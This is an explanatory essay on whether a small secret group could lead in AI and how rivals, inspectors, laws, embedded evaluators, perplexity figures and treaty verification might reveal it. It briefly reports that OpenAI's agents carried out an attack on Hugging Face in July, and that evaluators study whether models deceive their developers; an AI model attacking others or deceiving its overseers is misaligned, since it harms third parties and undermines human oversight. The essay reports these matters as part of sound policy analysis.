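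The assessor should also test the system's older skills before and after the week, because a system that learned the new language but forgot how to write ordinary programs would not have solved continual learning. Training a neural network on something new can damage its existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. 凤凰网 explains that cautious updates may teach a model too little, while larger ones can unpredictably change its earlier abilities and its safe behaviour.

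The number of tasks matters as well. Suppose that the private system completes 60% of its tasks and the baseline 40%. If each attempts n separate tasks, the typical random error in the difference is about

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 20 tasks, the error is 15 percentage points, so luck could easily explain much of the 20-point gap. With 100 tasks, it is 7 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Giving both systems the same tasks usually reduces the error further, because neither can benefit from an easier set.

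A group that passed the test would still have to estimate how long its rivals would need to catch up, and one of them might already have an unreleased model that could pass it too.

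## What inspection, disclosure and intelligence can reveal

A private group that has tested its own system still needs to know whether anyone else has a better one, and governments would like to know too. For example, a group of 30 people with no product or revenue might train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used for GPT-3 and a twentieth of that used for GPT-4. Running at 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the training in 29 days, which would cost about $2 million if each chip rented for $3 an hour.

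### Looking from outside

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to find. Epoch AI keeps a public database of them, built from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Heat can also show whether machines are running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, published thermal images showing at least 33 hot gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although xAI had applied for permits for 15.

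The example group's 1,000 chips would use about 1.4 megawatts including cooling, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes. If the group rented the chips, they would fill a few rows in another company's building. Satellite images and power records would not reveal a programme of this size, and might not reveal a much larger one in a data centre with many customers.

Chip sales records could reveal smaller groups, since very few companies make advanced AI chips, but sellers and governments lose track of many chips. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Governments also deliberately ignore small orders. An American export rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May, would have let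 buyers in most countries order about 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. A group that rents chips doesn't appear in sales records. The cloud company knows how many chips the group used and for how long, but usually not what the group trained.

Staff records are more useful for finding small groups. If several well-known researchers leave for the same unknown employer, their profiles and former colleagues will probably reveal the move. Patent records are less useful, because a group that relies on secrecy has no reason to apply for patents. Even if it does apply, the application normally stays private for 18 months.

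Secret research can sometimes be detected because the researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He could notice this because he knew who should have been publishing, so the same method would not reveal a group of unknown researchers.

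Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has made the most thorough public search for first-principles AGI work in China. Its researchers read Chinese-language papers, government plans and institute websites, while GCRI's surveys were mainly limited to English sources. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) identified 30 Chinese institutions working on general AI through machine learning, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas and colleagues, 2025) describes leading Chinese scientists' doubts that language models alone can lead to general intelligence, and official support for other approaches.

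One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. It aims to build AI that learns many tasks from little data, and in 2024 it presented a virtual child called Tong Tong. CSET can find institutes like this because they publish papers, recruit openly and receive state money. With this method, CSET would miss a privately funded group that published nothing, and would struggle to judge the best work of a visible institute that kept its results secret.

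Spies can find out what a group does not publish. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, as The New York Times reported a year later. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury later convicted of stealing trade secrets, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres, but Google did not find out until December 2023.

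An insider can also expose a very large programme that other methods have missed. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. But a spy agency can target a group only if it knows the group exists and thinks it important, and a group of thirty unknown people has few secrets that look worth stealing. If an agency did discover that a group had a hidden lead, it would have good reasons not to tell the public or the group's rivals.

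### What the law requires

None of the three main laws on advanced AI would make the example group report anything about its model.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | No threshold | Excludes research and development before release |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for most duties | No general exemption |
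| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for most duties | Exempts academic research at universities |

The EU AI Act also has lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough minimum for these duties, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The example group's model could therefore qualify. But the duties start only when a developer puts its model on the market, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before then.

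The California and New York thresholds are a hundred times the group's compute, so its lack of revenue makes no difference. The revenue rule matters for richer companies. Suppose a Californian company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales trains an unreleased model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 53, it must report certain serious safety incidents and must not punish whistleblowers. It does not have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using the model internally, because those duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It has to publish a report on the model only when it makes the model available to others.

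The United States also briefly had a rule about hardware. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about computer clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The example group would have had a hundredth of that computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The system Byrnes describes would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. To cover it, lawmakers would have to divide the California threshold by 5,000. The law would then apply to many ordinary research projects, and officials would have to pick out the important one.

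The group would still leave ordinary business records. An American company that sells shares privately usually has to file a short form that tells the Securities and Exchange Commission who its executives are and how much it wants to raise. A group that pays for its own work would not file one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the leading companies now show outsiders more than these laws require. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do this too, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested that future AI legislation include such evaluators.

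Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. But it does not give them access to the architecture of its models. METR could therefore discover that an unreleased model was far better than any on sale without learning whether a new design was the reason.

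An earlier METR project at Anthropic, separate from this arrangement, shows how much an inspection can find. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. The first of the three had therefore finished training at least three months before METR published its report on 5 November.

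Outsiders could not easily have seen this acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR also judged that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

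Readers have to trust METR on much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is more credible because it has been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the argument about the risks of AI research in an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

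OpenAI's evaluators have less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo has six people for four months and Transluce has six weeks, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and can choose which employees Apollo talks to.

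These evaluators mainly study whether models deceive their developers and whether anyone would notice. Some can examine unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but their published tasks do not include measuring OpenAI's lead.

Even people with good access can struggle to understand what they see. Three researchers who investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face spent six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that this analysis often missed important details or was wrong.

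METR's staff now have some access to unreleased work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may know more than anyone else about the gap between the two. Their agreements probably prevent them from publishing a comparison or telling a private group how it ranks. They also have no inside knowledge of a group that has never given them access.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

The perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November include unreleased models. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, and a lower score means the model predicts text better. OpenAI tests the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts some of the scores back to perplexity, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

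| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which. He also reports that the scores improved much faster in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly because AI systems helped.

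Before that, the scores had hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores explains the shape of the curve. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible.

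If the flat period is real, a large lead can fail to show up in perplexity. During those three years OpenAI developed o1, which led every public rival for about three months. Perplexity doesn't measure gains from step-by-step reasoning, so o1's lead would barely have appeared in these figures.

Comparing laboratories is possible but takes some care. A model that splits text into longer tokens has to predict more at each step, so it usually gets a higher log-perplexity. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte instead:

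bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.8 and four bytes per token scores 0.29, as does one with a log-perplexity of 0.6 and three bytes per token. The two predict the text equally well, although the second looks much better on OpenAI's measure.

Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. According to Suleyman, MAI-2 Base did about as well as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That put Microsoft behind OpenAI's newest models in pretraining, unless it had a better, unreported model.

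Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A laboratory that trains on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better without being more capable in general. Using several kinds of text would help, especially text written after every model had finished training. Researchers at Google DeepMind also note in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a good score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

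Perplexity could be badly misleading for a system that is not a language model, even if someone found a way to calculate it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. A system that could learn any job as well as a person might therefore score worse than a language model from 2020.

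Pachocki also writes in his essay that deep learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years", and he thinks AI systems could find many such insights in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, a small group relying on a secret insight would be competing with the large laboratories' models as well as their researchers.

### Checking an international agreement

If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes ways to check, most of which depend on knowing where AI chips are and how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips,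 two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined cheat.

In an earlier paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor training. Each chip would occasionally record a kind of fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later collect some of the chips, repeat small parts of the training from the developer's record, and check that the results match the fingerprints. They would not need to inspect every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them.

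Suppose inspectors examine 1% of all AI chips, chosen at random. The chance that they examine at least one of the m chips in a secret run is

1 − 0.99ᵐ

which is over 99.99% for the example group's 1,000 chips and about 10% for a run on ten chips. This assumes that the inspectors know about every chip. Smuggled and unregistered chips would lower the chance.

Ideas leave far less to inspect. A few people can develop a theory on paper and test it on chips they own for other reasons, and their work may look like ordinary research until a late stage. Inspectors would have to read private notes and question researchers, which could spread the idea that the agreement was meant to contain. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If efficiency triples every year, a run that stays within the limit can do nine times as much after two years.

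In 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, meant to address both problems. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require registration of clusters larger than 16 H100s, and restrict research into better algorithms. The example group would be exactly at the training limit and would have to register its chips. A group with ten H100s would not have to register, so the authorities would probably learn of any violation of the research rules only if somebody told them.

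### Would it help to know?

Better information about rivals might not make AI development safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

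A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

up to the maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

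s = c / (n × e − e + 1)

again up to 1. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins with

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its advantage in capability over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take fewer precautions and overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams.

| μ | e | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows itself | Everyone knows everything |
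|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in all three cases, which agrees with the paper's conclusion that information can increase the danger. But real teams know a good deal about their own systems, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about rivals doesn't change the danger in the first case, increases it in the second and reduces it in the third.

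*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how revealing capabilities affects risk-taking when a small advantage makes a team more likely to win but does not guarantee it. In this model, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Teams that discover they are far ahead or far behind can take fewer risks, while teams that discover they are in a close race take more. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much a small advantage improves a team's chance of winning.

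Measured gaps between the known laboratories are mostly weeks or months, so sharing more information would often confirm that the race is close. A private group that discovered it was years ahead could slow down and still lead, but it might not. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found German documents showing that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States finished the bomb for other reasons.

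Knowing how careful rivals are could be more useful than knowing how capable they are. OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In the race model, if every team took full precautions (s = 1), the strongest team would still win and there would be no disaster. But each team is tempted to cheat, so the others would need a way to check its precautions. This is closer to what embedded evaluators do.

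A hidden group could undo such an agreement even if it were behind. If the strongest known team has a capability of 0.9 and keeps its promise to choose s = 1, its score is −0.1. A hidden group with a capability of 0.4 would then win by choosing any s below 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be more than half.
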